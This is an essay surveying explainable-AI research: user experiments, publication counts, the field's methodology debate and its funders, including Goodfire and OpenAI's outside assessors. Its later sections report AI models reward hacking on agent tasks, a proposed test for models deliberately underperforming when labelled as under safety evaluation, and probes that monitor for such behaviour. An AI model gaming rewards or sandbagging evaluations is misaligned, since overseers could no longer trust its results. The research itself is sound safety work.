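An average score can't show whether people have become better at telling good advice from bad. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) measured this in two experiments with experts. Factory workers at Siemens inspected 200 images of electronic products for defects, and 113 American radiologists inspected 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Everyone saw a score from the AI, and a randomly chosen half also saw a heatmap of the parts of the image that the score was based on.

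| Group | Followed right advice (%) | Overruled wrong advice (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 93.5 | 86.4 | 88.6 |
| Factory workers, score and heatmap | 98.6 | 96.9 | 96.3 |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4 | 57.7 | 79.1 |
| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 82.1 | 50.8 | 83.8 |

Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on faulty and faultless items, so the more common kind doesn't dominate. The heatmap raised balanced accuracy in both experiments without slowing people down, but for different reasons. The factory workers followed more of the AI's correct advice and rejected more of its wrong advice. With the heatmap, nearly three-quarters of them scored higher than the AI alone, which reached 95.6 per cent.

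With the heatmap, the radiologists were more willing to follow the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. They improved because they had been rejecting a lot of correct advice, particularly on healthy lungs. They found 90.4 per cent of the X-rays with lesions whether or not they had the heatmap, so the whole improvement came from fewer false alarms. If the AI had been less accurate, the same change in behaviour could have made their diagnoses worse.

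The difference is probably due in large part to the tasks. When a heatmap highlights a corner of a circuit board, a worker can compare it with a picture of a faultless product and see whether a component is missing. A radiologist looking at a highlighted shadow still has to judge whether it is a lesion. The heatmap may also have helped the factory workers just by showing them where to look, which doesn't require them to understand the AI.

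Trust had a similarly mixed effect in an experiment with dermatologists, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. Those who trusted the system more made better use of right advice but were worse at resisting wrong advice, a problem researchers call over-reliance. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, identifies 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. Relevant explanations were among the things that helped, but three of the 11 studies still reported problems such as over-reliance, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or clinicians were short of time.

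Explanations can also help people without medical training. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, lay readers answered questions about radiology reports with an AI's help, and their final answers matched the experts' more often when the AI gave explanations.

### Reasons written by a language model

A heatmap leaves people to work out what the highlighted area means, while a language model can supply a fluent argument. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that tested such arguments. In it, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 early-stage innovations. They worked without AI, with an AI's recommendations, or with recommendations and written reasons.

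Evaluators made better decisions with AI recommendations than alone, whether or not the recommendations came with written reasons. Adding the reasons made evaluators more likely to follow the AI but did not improve their decisions further. They complied most when the reasons were persuasive and the comments on different criteria were consistent with each other. A language model can also write persuasive, consistent reasons for a bad recommendation, so neither quality is a good guide to whether the recommendation is right.

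The effect was strongest for rejections. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a trade-press account of the research, the written reasons led evaluators to reject substantially more ideas that an independent expert panel would have advanced. A persuasive paragraph could similarly lead a loan officer at the bank to refuse applicants she would otherwise have accepted, and the bank would never find out whether those applicants would have repaid.

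### The "fewer than 1 per cent" finding

Many new explanation methods are never tested with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to search titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large research database. Excluding reviews, they found 18,254 English-language papers that mentioned explainable AI or a close variant, such as "interpretable machine learning".

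They then kept only papers whose title or abstract also contained a phrase combining a word such as "human" or "user" with one such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". This left 253 papers. Three people scored each one and discarded 16 as off topic. A paper counted as validated if its authors had tested the method in any kind of experiment with people. Comparing an explanation with labels people had provided earlier did not count, nor did arguing that a model was explainable by design and needed no test.

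Of the 237 remaining papers, 128 passed, which is 54 per cent of the papers the researchers scored but only 0.7 per cent of the original 18,254. The headline figure of 0.7 per cent rests on the assumption that none of the other 18,001 papers tested anything with people, and nobody read them to check. The search would have missed an abstract that used only the common phrase "user study", or one that described an experiment with 40 radiologists without using any of the listed phrases. The original 18,254 probably also include many papers that discuss explainability without proposing a method to test.

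The 0.7 per cent is therefore best read as a minimum. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would leave the share at only 7 per cent. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, about one in five of which evaluated a method with users. That figure is a better guide to papers that propose methods, but it is still low for a field that aims to make AI understandable to people.

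The standard for passing was also lenient. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many papers asked participants little more than whether an explanation seemed explainable, or whether it was better than an obviously bad one. These questions measure plausibility, but the experiment with written reasons shows that people can find an explanation persuasive without making better decisions.

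### Where explanations have helped

The clearest practical success is debugging. Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2026) report in *X-SYS* that explanations of single outputs serve mainly as internal debugging tools in deployed systems. Earlier, LIME showed that a text classifier relied on the word "Posting", and readable models helped Con Edison's engineers find errors in their data. Even Afroogh and colleagues, who want the field to abandon its present course, accept that its tools are useful for debugging. Engineers can also tolerate unreliable explanations when debugging, because they can test them. If an explanation suggests that the bank's network depends on a branch code, the engineer can change that code and run the network again, so a false lead wastes only a little of her time.

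Explanations may also help people learn, provided they find out whether their answers were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. In a typical experiment, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never found out the correct answers. Only ten papers included any conditions with this feedback.

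In experiments with explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.30). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This suggests that people can learn from feedback which explanations tend to accompany good advice. But the positive estimate comes from only 24 results, and its uncertainty range includes zero. No experiment in the set gave feedback to some people but not others, and Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do.

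People can also learn the wrong thing from an explanation. *Don't Be Fooled* (2025) reports an experiment with 160 people in which some received correct advice with an incorrect explanation. They picked up faulty reasoning from the explanation and did worse when they later worked without the AI. Checking only whether the advice was right would have missed this harm. A trainee loan officer could likewise make good decisions with the network's help while learning bad reasons for them.

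People can also use explanations to contest decisions, which the meta-analyses don't measure because they count correct answers. Suppose the bank tells the refused applicant that three missed payments counted against her, and her own records show two. She can ask the bank to correct the error, and in some places the law gives her a right to contest the decision. She doesn't need to predict what the network will do in other cases. But the explanation has to be faithful, or correcting the record won't change the decision. The case for this use rests more on such reasoning than on trials.

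In all of these uses, the person can check the explanation against something other than the AI, such as a circuit board, a corrected dataset, the right answer or her own bank records. A loan officer deciding on a new application often has nothing to check it against. She may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and she never learns whether the people she refused would have repaid. So it isn't surprising that *Exploring the impact of explainable AI*, a study of tasks such as predicting loan repayment, calls the evidence on feature-based explanations inconclusive.

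### Choosing which explanation to show

An explanation can be true and still answer a question that nobody asked. If the applicant wants to know what to change before applying again, a list of feature attributions won't tell her, however faithful it is. Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, set out this difficulty formally. They describe a user's uncertainty as

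$$\omega=(x,y,\phi)$$

where x is the input, y is the model's output and φ is the gap in her understanding, including why she wants to fill it. Out of all the available techniques E, only a subset E*(ω) can resolve that uncertainty. The selection problem occurs when the chosen technique ê is outside the subset:

$$\hat e\notin E^*(\omega)$$

Vlases and Morrison argue that people think of questions in ordinary language, whereas most explanation software requires somebody to choose a technique. Either the user chooses, perhaps without knowing what a counterfactual is, or the developer chooses in advance without knowing what the user will ask. Their conclusion that the choice is unreliable depends on the premise that users can't be assumed to match questions to techniques, and they propose studies to find out how often users fail to do so.

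Their solution is to have a language model send the user's typed question to a suitable explanation tool. They outline a version for medical images with four techniques but have not yet compared it with an ordinary interface. The language model could also choose an unsuitable tool, and a user who sees only the resulting explanation might not notice. The model could reduce this risk by first asking what the user wants the explanation for.

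Existing experiments don't show how much a better match would help. Haag found small effects for feature attributions (0.11) and examples (0.07) and none for counterfactuals (−0.02), with no significant difference between the three. Haag suggests that the same type of explanation may help with one task and hinder another, which would fit Vlases and Morrison's argument. The result is equally consistent with the type of explanation making little difference. To tell which is true, researchers would have to vary both the question and the technique, but many studies compare techniques without considering whether they suit the task.

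Showing several types of explanation together can increase mental effort, according to *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review that includes 20 papers on explanations. Letting people ask follow-up questions seems more promising. Afroogh and colleagues cite an analysis of 34 explanation systems from 2019 to 2021, which found that interaction contributed most to users' understanding but was the feature that systems used least. One obstacle is speed. Labarta and colleagues note that a system has to respond within about a second to avoid interrupting someone's train of thought, and some explanation methods take far more computation than others.

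The right technique can also produce more than one explanation, such as the two counterfactuals about the applicant's income and her years in the job. A system that only picks the technique can't choose between them, so the bank may have to ask her which change she could realistically make.

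## How fast is academic interest growing, and what does the new work consist of?

Researchers publish many more papers on explainable AI than they did a decade ago, but counts of those papers differ widely. The most consistent yearly series comes from the *AI Index Report 2026*, by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). It covers papers accepted at six conferences. ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS are the leading machine learning conferences, AAAI covers AI more broadly, and AIES and FAccT specialise in ethics and fairness. Stanford HAI finds papers on responsible AI by keyword and sorts them into four subjects, one of which is transparency and explainability.

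| Year | Transparency and explainability papers | All responsible AI papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 134 | 489 |
| 2021 | 189 | 644 |
| 2022 | 231 | 696 |
| 2023 | 393 | 992 |
| 2024 | 355 | 1,278 |
| 2025 | 405 | 1,521 |

The number of explainability papers tripled in five years, but more than half of the increase came in 2023. The number fell by 10 per cent in 2024, although Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) put that year's growth in all responsible AI papers at 28.8 per cent. The 2025 total was only 3 per cent higher than the 2023 total. Security and safety, which rose from 276 papers in 2023 to 641 in 2025, is now the largest of the four subjects.

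### Growth compared with AI research as a whole

AI research of every kind has been growing. Stanford HAI counts about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, an average increase of roughly 9 per cent a year. Explainability papers at the six conferences grew by about 25 per cent a year between 2020 and 2025.

That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the conferences also expanded. Responsible AI has made up around 8 per cent of accepted papers at the four general conferences since 2019, apart from a temporary rise at AAAI. Explainability made up 27 per cent of the responsible AI papers in both 2020 and 2025. These figures suggest that explainability research has grown about as fast as the conferences.

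Studies that search large databases of journal and conference papers find faster growth. Celepkolu and colleagues analysed 13,961 Web of Science records and found that explainable AI publications grew by around 62 per cent between 2023 and 2024, according to *A Bibliometric Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Shrinivasa, Swamy and colleagues, 2026). AI publications as a whole grew by 6.3 per cent over the same period. The six conferences accepted fewer explainability papers in 2024 than in 2023, so much of the growth was probably in journals and in fields that apply existing methods.

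Shrinivasa and colleagues also searched OpenAlex, an open database of research. They found very few papers before 2018, a gradual rise from 2019, a steep one after 2020 and the highest numbers in 2023 and 2024. The count for 2025 is lower, which they attribute to papers the database had not yet indexed.

Their search returned exactly 3,000 documents, of which they kept 1,521. The round total looks like a download limit, and the papers they kept averaged 123 citations each, which is very high. The search may therefore have favoured well-known papers. If so, the yearly figures are a better guide to when influential work appeared than to how much work was published.

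### How names distort the counts

*Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (2023) gives several reasons the field's papers are hard to count. Researchers work in separate communities that seldom publish in the same places. Many who study how to explain AI don't use the label "XAI", which is much newer than the field. The letters also have other meanings, including people's names, and since 2023 "xAI" has been the name of an AI company.

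A field can seem to grow when researchers adopt a new label for the same kind of work. Suppose they publish 100 papers on the subject every year, but 20 of them use the term "explainable AI" in 2018 and 80 use it in 2024. A keyword search would find four times as many papers in 2024, although the total hadn't changed.

Searches can also miss real growth. Shrinivasa and colleagues searched for "explainable AI", "XAI", "explainability" and "interpretable machine learning", so they would have missed a paper that described its subject only as "mechanistic interpretability". Choices like these have a large effect on the count even within one database. *Exploring explainable AI* (Sharma, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) analysed 4,781 publications from Scopus, while Suh and colleagues found 18,254 there a year later.

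The definition of an explainability paper can even determine whether the count rises or falls. Moshkovitz and colleagues selected papers by searching abstracts for four words, including "interpretability", and then had a language model judge which were mainly about explaining models. Their published percentages imply that ICML and NeurIPS together had about 152 such papers in 2023 and 207 in 2024, a rise of 36 per cent. Stanford HAI's count for six conferences, including those two, fell over the same period.

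Even the second method relies on how researchers describe their own work. Srinivas (2026), who co-wrote the study, remarks in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* that researchers can make a paper an interpretability paper just by calling it one.

### Countries, disciplines and companies

Country rankings also depend on the search. Shrinivasa and colleagues rank the United States first with 373 papers, followed by the United Kingdom (167), Germany (151), India (148) and China (137). *Analysis and Visualization of Scientific Studies* ranks China first with 6,027 of 13,818 records, but its Web of Science search covered knowledge graphs (a way of storing facts as linked items) as well as explainable AI.

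Stanford HAI's country figures cover all responsible AI papers at the six conferences. The United States led China by 788 to 322 in 2024, but China led by 812 to 394 in 2025. Stanford HAI considers the reversal consistent with China's lead in AI publishing generally. But it would be surprising if American output had halved in a year when the conferences accepted more of these papers, so a change in how authors' countries were recorded may partly explain the reversal.

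The work spans many disciplines. The 1,521 papers in the OpenAlex study came from 589 journals, conference series and other outlets, and their keywords include medicine, psychology, political science and management. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* dates the largest bursts of growth outside computer science to 2016, 2018 and 2021.

Surveys of the field are prominent among the most cited papers. Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes ranks second, with 8,270 citations, compared with 4,905 for the paper that introduced LIME. Shrinivasa and colleagues take such citations as a sign of progress towards interpretable models. But researchers may also cite Rudin to acknowledge the objection before explaining a black box anyway.

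According to Stanford HAI, companies produced 11.5 per cent of AI papers with a known affiliation in 2024, while academia produced 68.1 per cent and government bodies 12.4 per cent. In the United States, companies produced about a quarter. There seems to be no comparable figure for explainable AI alone.

Shrinivasa and colleagues list the 20 institutions with the most citations in the field. The only company among them is the research arm of the Spanish telecoms firm Telefónica, which is there because of a single survey with 8,402 citations. The list probably understates the role of companies, because the search terms leave out much mechanistic work and many company researchers publish it on their own websites. Affiliations also don't show which university researchers receive company money, for example through fellowships.

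Individual papers can have a very different mix of company and university authors. The position paper by Moshkovitz and colleagues has ten authors, of whom six listed only a company (Google, Bosch, eBay, Amazon or Microsoft), three listed only a university and one listed both.

### What 617 papers contain

That position paper, which ICML published in 2026, gives the most detailed recent account of what explainability researchers produce. It grew out of "XAI in Action", a workshop at NeurIPS 2023. Srinivas, one of the organisers, recalls that they asked specifically for practical applications and received surprisingly few. To find out whether this was typical, Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 617 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They date the papers to 2023 and 2024, but their results also include ICLR 2025.

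The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to do, not the quality of the work. It classified 77 per cent of the papers as proposing a new method as their main contribution. Only 11 per cent included a user study, and the same share gave a formal definition. About a fifth emphasised theory, but when the researchers looked more closely, the theory was usually about something peripheral to explanation.

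To check the model's answers, the researchers picked 25 paper-question pairs and answered them by hand. They agreed with the model on 22 of them (88 per cent). With a sample this small, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70 to 96 per cent, and each of the 20 questions received little more than one check on average.

Errors matter most for the rarest answers. If the model wrongly labelled 12 per cent of papers without a user study as having one, the survey would show user studies in 12 per cent of papers even if none had one. The two figures of 11 per cent are therefore rough. An error rate of this size could not overturn the finding that most papers propose new methods. The same may be equally true of other branches of machine learning, which the survey did not cover.

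The results for successive editions of each conference show how the work is changing.

| Share of explainability papers (%) | NeurIPS, 2023 and 2024 | ICML, 2023 and 2024 | ICLR, 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly about mechanistic interpretability | 17.7, then 23.4 | 7.9, then 17.3 | 19.6, then 30.1 |
| Mainly about feature attribution | 18.4, then 11.1 | 23.7, then 24.7 | 15.2, then 15.3 |
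| Include a formal definition | 7.0, then 7.1 | 15.8, then 9.9 | 14.1, then 11.0 |
| Include a user study | 11.4, then 11.1 | 10.5, then 8.6 | 10.9, then 11.0 |

Mechanistic interpretability became more common at all three conferences, while formal definitions and user studies did not. Some of the changes involve few papers, and the 7.9 per cent at ICML in 2023 represents only three. Across all six editions, the most common topic was explanation through concepts, including sparse autoencoders, at 31 per cent. Mechanistic interpretability accounted for 19 per cent and feature attribution for 18 per cent. A paper could count under more than one topic.

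As a check, Moshkovitz and colleagues asked the same questions about papers from two conferences in 2025. The language model classified 79 of 2,871 papers at CVPR, a computer vision conference, and 108 of 1,978 at ACL, a language conference, as explainability work. Most of these papers again proposed new methods (77 per cent at CVPR and 66 per cent at ACL). User studies were more common than in the main analysis, at 19 and 20 per cent, but formal definitions were rarer, with none at CVPR and 4 per cent at ACL.

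The paper claims that explanations rarely influence real work, yet 76 per cent of papers in the main survey claimed to demonstrate a concrete benefit in experiments, such as finding a bug or making a model more accurate. A benefit on a standard dataset was enough to count, even if nobody outside the research team had used the method. Both statements can be true if researchers often show that a method could be useful but seldom test it in a workplace.

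### What users of the methods report

Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked people with direct experience of explanation methods about a recent project. Of 43 respondents, nine had used only interpretable models, so the main results cover the other 34. Respondents could choose more than one answer to each question.

| Answer | Share of the 34 (%) |
|---|---|
| Chose a method because it was easy to use or well documented | 52.9 |
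| Chose it because it was popular | 47.1 |
| Chose it because rigorous research supported it | 29.4 |
| Compared explanations with expert knowledge | 44.1 |
| Used a quantitative measure of correctness | 35.3 |
| Ran a user study | 11.8 |
| Did not know how to check an explanation's quality | 44.1 |
| Found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users | 44.1 |
| Had trouble fitting the method into existing work | 38.2 |

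Despite these difficulties, 76.5 per cent said that explanations had helped significantly (44.1 per cent) or moderately (32.4 per cent). These answers are self-reported, and nearly half of the group did not know how to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Almost a quarter had either not checked whether their explanations were correct or assumed that they were because they matched expectations, which shows only that they were plausible.

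The sample is too small and too academic to represent the people who use explanations at work. Each respondent accounts for 2.9 percentage points. Of the respondents, 70.6 per cent worked in academia and 17.6 per cent in industry. Only three said complying with regulations was a goal, but that number might be very different in a survey of banks. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part.

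The nine people left out of the main results were more satisfied. Seven said their interpretable models had helped significantly, and two said moderately. Six had chosen a method because rigorous research supported it. Their satisfaction fits the argument that interpretable models avoid the problem of checking a separate explanation, but it is weak evidence because the group was small and had already chosen such models.

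### The case for foundations first

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that the field should have agreed on what its methods are meant to achieve before developing them. Without that agreement, nobody can show that a new method is better than an old one, so hundreds of papers haven't produced measurable progress. Unlike Afroogh and colleagues, they don't think that explaining a black box is self-defeating. They also don't want researchers to stop developing methods, and their criticism largely exempts work whose main aim is scientific understanding of a network's internals.

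They identify four connected tasks for researchers: defining what an explanation is for, specifying the properties it needs, testing whether it has them and working out what people can do with it. A failure at any stage can make the rest useless. For example, a heatmap may correctly highlight a breast lesion that a radiologist has already found, but not help the radiologist diagnose it or decide what to do next.

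Tests with people are slow and expensive, so the paper proposes a compromise called task-grounded objective evaluation. Researchers would first check that an automatic score predicts how well people do a specific task, and then use the score instead of further tests with people. At the bank, they might measure whether more stable explanations, meaning ones that change less between runs, help loan officers reject more of the network's wrong advice. The bank could use stability to compare new methods for that task only if the test showed that they do.

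Moshkovitz and colleagues believe practitioners ignore existing scores because nobody has shown that the scores matter in real work. Their survey doesn't establish this, because it included no question about why people had avoided quantitative measures. Some may not have known which one to use.

The last task concerns what a person can change. An engineer can retrain the bank's network or correct its data, but a loan officer who sees that the network relies on postcodes may have no authority to do either. The paper therefore recommends that developers specify who may act on an explanation, what they may change and how the change reaches the model.

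It ends with five criteria for judging a paper on explainability:

1. **Definition.** The paper states a precise goal, tied to a particular use and audience.
2. **Falsifiable claims.** Some experiment could show that its main claim is wrong.
3. **Faithfulness.** It tests whether explanations match the model, and doesn't treat a convincing picture as proof.
4. **Application.** It describes a concrete use, since "helps trust" is too vague.
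5. **Evaluation in context.** It tests the method with the intended users in the intended setting, or with a substitute that researchers have validated for the task.

Srinivas says that a good paper may not meet all five and admits that the group's own papers don't always do so. He makes an exception for the second, because he thinks researchers should consider dropping claims that nobody could easily disprove. Moshkovitz and colleagues also want conference reviewers to give credit for defining a problem or designing a good test. Without that change, a researcher who spends a year on either is less likely to get published than one who invents another method.

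A precise definition doesn't guarantee a useful method, however. Counterfactual explanations are the paper's main example of a well-defined goal, but they didn't improve people's performance in the experiments Haag reviewed. Those experiments didn't test whether counterfactuals help people respond to decisions about themselves, which is the use Wachter and colleagues intended. The example therefore supports the fifth criterion as much as the first.

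### Should theory come first?

Moshkovitz and colleagues discuss three objections. One is that many current methods are so flawed that researchers should discard them and try others rather than waste effort building a theory around them. They reply that foundations need not be theorems about existing methods. A clear goal and a good test would also apply to methods not yet invented, and would help researchers decide which methods to discard.

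Another objection is that quick empirical work helps sooner. A rough method may give an engineer with a faulty model a useful clue in an afternoon, while a theory could take years. The paper concedes the short-term benefit but expects strong foundations to produce larger and more lasting ones. The objection is stronger than this reply suggests for debugging, where the engineer can check each clue, but much weaker for a refused applicant, who can't run the model to check an explanation.

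The third objection is that theory often follows practice. Deep learning succeeded long before anyone could explain why it worked, and its theory is still incomplete. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning had a clear measure of success, because researchers could see models becoming more accurate on shared benchmarks. Srinivas points to ImageNet, a large image classification test that most computer vision researchers accepted as a measure of progress, but explainability has no equivalent test.

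This answer is right about the field as a whole but too pessimistic about parts of it. *AxBench* let researchers compare steering methods without first settling what a concept is, and audits of models with a planted goal have a known right answer. In such cases, an agreed task can largely substitute for the definition that Moshkovitz and colleagues want.

Feature attribution is a better example of what they fear. SHAP and integrated gradients came with mathematical conditions, but these did not specify what a user should be able to conclude from a score. Five years passed before Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the scores alone reveal little about how a model responds to a change in its input.

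## Who is putting money into the field, and what are they paying for?

The main funders of research on explaining AI are AI companies that fund their own teams, venture investors, governments, and companies or charities that support outside researchers. Nobody can add the published figures together, because some are planned budgets, some are investments in a whole company, and some are only staff counts.

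### Company teams, governments and universities

AI companies seldom disclose what their interpretability teams cost, so the best substitute is a rough headcount. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time staff work on reverse-engineering networks. Only some of them work for AI companies, since the researchers it names include university professors as well as Chris Olah of Anthropic and Leo Gao of OpenAI. The estimate also leaves out work on feature attribution and interpretable models. If each person cost $500,000 a year, including computing, the total would be $50 million to $100 million, but the headcount and the assumed cost could each be wrong by a factor of two.

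DARPA's programme is still the clearest example of government funding. At the rates DARPA planned in 2016, its eleven development teams would have cost $9 million to $22 million a year, or about $35 million to $90 million by 2021. Actual spending may have differed. Governments also employ researchers directly, as the UK does at its AI Security Institute, but monitoring and interpretability are only part of the institute's work.

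Company support for university research can be much smaller. In October 2026 Mace AI, a security company based in Miami, announced that it would fund one doctoral student at the University of Virginia for the 2026–27 academic year, with an option to renew. The student will work on interpretability, explainability and safety in Chirag Agarwal's Aikyam Lab. Neither Mace AI (2026) nor UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research* gives the amount.

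Mace AI attacks its customers' AI agents to find weaknesses before hackers do, so it has a commercial interest in knowing why an agent misbehaves. Its co-founder, Greg Frank, argues that outsiders should be able to inspect the methods a company uses to judge safety. He also wants researchers to work out how to measure harm that several agents cause together, since examining each agent separately may not explain what the group did.

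### Goodfire's funding

Venture investors have announced much larger sums. Goodfire, the interpretability company that tested circuit tracing on GPT-2, raised $50 million less than a year after its founding. Pillsbury (2025), the law firm that advised Goodfire, announced the deal in April 2025. Menlo Ventures led the round, and Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic as another investor. Anthropic therefore funds this research through both its own team and its stake in Goodfire.

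In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. According to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, B Capital led the round, and the investors included Salesforce's venture arm and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Torrence, in *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B*, puts Goodfire's total funding at $209 million, so the company had raised about $9 million before its two large rounds.

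Goodfire's $1.25 billion valuation reflects what investors think the company could eventually earn, not what is being spent on research. If it includes the new investment, as such figures usually do, the investors paid $150 million for about 12 per cent of the company. That $150 million has to cover sales and product development as well as research, but it is still more than DARPA's eleven teams would have cost over four years at the planned rates, before adjusting for inflation.

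A much higher figure appeared in November 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that its leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, had spoken with the startup several times. OpenAI's staff had spent the summer trying to understand how its AI caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire.

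Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be worth more if it didn't sell. The possible price was at least four times the February valuation, but nobody paid it, so it is weaker evidence of the company's worth than a price investors actually paid for shares.

### Outside researchers at OpenAI

Goodfire will work inside OpenAI as one of four outside assessors, alongside Transluce, METR and Apollo Research, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. Goodfire's researchers will monitor and debug training runs by analysing the models' activations. Their work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the extra help but says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

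Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that neither the lab nor its staff will accept payment, although OpenAI will cover computing, devices and a place to work. Refusing a fee removes one possible source of influence, but OpenAI still has to approve the staff and decides on any requests for more access. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

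In Transluce's own research, *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training an AI assistant to answer questions about another model by learning from a huge number of experiments on it. Each experiment would be a short program. For example, to test whether a model deliberately underperforms in safety tests, a program could give it the same tasks with and without the label "SAFETY EVAL" and compare the quality of its answers.

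Researchers can check the assistant's prediction by running the program, so they don't need to know in advance what an activation contains. They do need to know this when they train an activation oracle. The program can still measure the wrong thing. For example, a model might give worse answers after the label because it became more cautious, without trying to hide its ability.

### What Goodfire sells

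Goodfire sells research projects and software. In the projects, its engineers work with a customer on a particular model, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* reports that this can easily cost seven figures. The software, Silico, costs companies $1,000 per user per month, so a team of ten would pay $120,000 a year. It includes an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on the customer's model, according to Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*.

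Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* lists results that give an idea of what customers want.

| Use | Model | Result that Goodfire reports |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | A robot's control model | Traced unstable behaviour to fragile internal features |
| Finding faults | EchoJEPA, trained on ultrasound videos of the heart | Identified which features encoded real motion and anatomy |
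| Monitoring | Language models that write out their reasoning | Detected when a model already had its answer, saving up to 68 per cent of tokens |
| Steering | A language model | Reduced false statements by 58 per cent |
| Steering | A model that proposes new materials | Produced about 30 per cent more viable candidates |

The seller chose these successes, and most buyers would want to reproduce them on their own models. They also show that a customer can want interpretability for reasons unrelated to explanation. For example, a company that stops a model from writing unnecessary reasoning saves money even if nobody learns how the model reached its answer.

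### Finding faults in training data

In September 2026, Ai2, a non-profit institute that releases its language models with their training data, described one of Goodfire's projects to find faults. Ai2's Olmo model had been through preference training, which teaches a model to favour the preferred response in each pair it sees. This made Olmo more capable in general but also more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as those for dangerous instructions presented as part of a story.

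Goodfire traced part of the problem to pairs in which the preferred response encouraged compliance and the rejected response discouraged it. The researchers could then change specific examples, retrain the model and measure whether it had become safer without losing its other improvements. This is a much stronger test than reading the examples and judging that they caused the problem.

Before the full training run, their method, predictive data debugging, estimates which behaviours a set of preferences will strengthen. It also revealed that training had made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish, a change nobody had thought to look for. A method that could find equally unexpected behaviour in the bank's network would be useful to an engineer there, but she would need the original training data, which few commercial developers,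 unlike Ai2, publish.

### Monitoring models in use

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) tested three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, for reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward through a shortcut without doing the intended task. On three sets of tasks for AI agents, between 50 and 96 per cent of the attempts contained reward hacking. These percentages depend heavily on what counts as reward hacking, because the examples range from copying a remembered solution to reasoning about hidden tests, which is less obviously cheating.

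The researchers wrote simple examples of code and used the difference in average activations to find a direction associated with reward hacking. They then searched internet text to find the passages that activated it most. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well in a speed test rather than to be fast in ordinary use. This suggests that the direction represents something broader than a pattern in the code examples.

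They also built probes to detect the signal. The probes caught some cases that a language model missed when reading the chain of thought, and they worked on kinds of data they had not been trained on. Much of their appeal is that they need little extra computation, because they use activations the model already produces, whereas a second language model has to read everything the first one writes.

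A buyer would also need to know the false alarm rate. Suppose a company runs an agent a million times a month and the agent cheats in 1,000 of those runs. A probe that catches 90 per cent of the cheating and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest runs would produce 900 correct alarms and nearly 10,000 false ones. The company would probably need a second, slower check on the flagged runs.

Monitoring can have a more modest purpose. In a project that Goodfire dates to October 2025, it worked with the Japanese technology company Rakuten to detect personal data, using probes on sparse autoencoder features. People can check such a probe fairly easily by reading a message and seeing whether it contains someone's address.

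### Steering during training

When Goodfire raised money in 2025, it promoted Ember, a platform that let users adjust a trained model's behaviour by changing its internal workings. The company has since put more effort into changing what a model learns during training. It used signals from inside a language model to guide reinforcement learning aimed at reducing false statements. Goodfire says each correction cost about one-ninetieth as much as using a second language model as a judge, and that scores on standard benchmarks did not fall.

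The model could learn to make false statements without producing the internal signal. The company's detector would then show an improvement that users did not experience. Customers should therefore count errors with a method that was not used in training, such as having people check the model's answers against reliable documents.

Guide Labs pursues the same goal in a different way, by selling a model built around named concepts that a user can amplify or suppress. In the medical test by Basu and colleagues, these adjustments worked no better than random ones, so customers have reason to ask for evidence on their own task.

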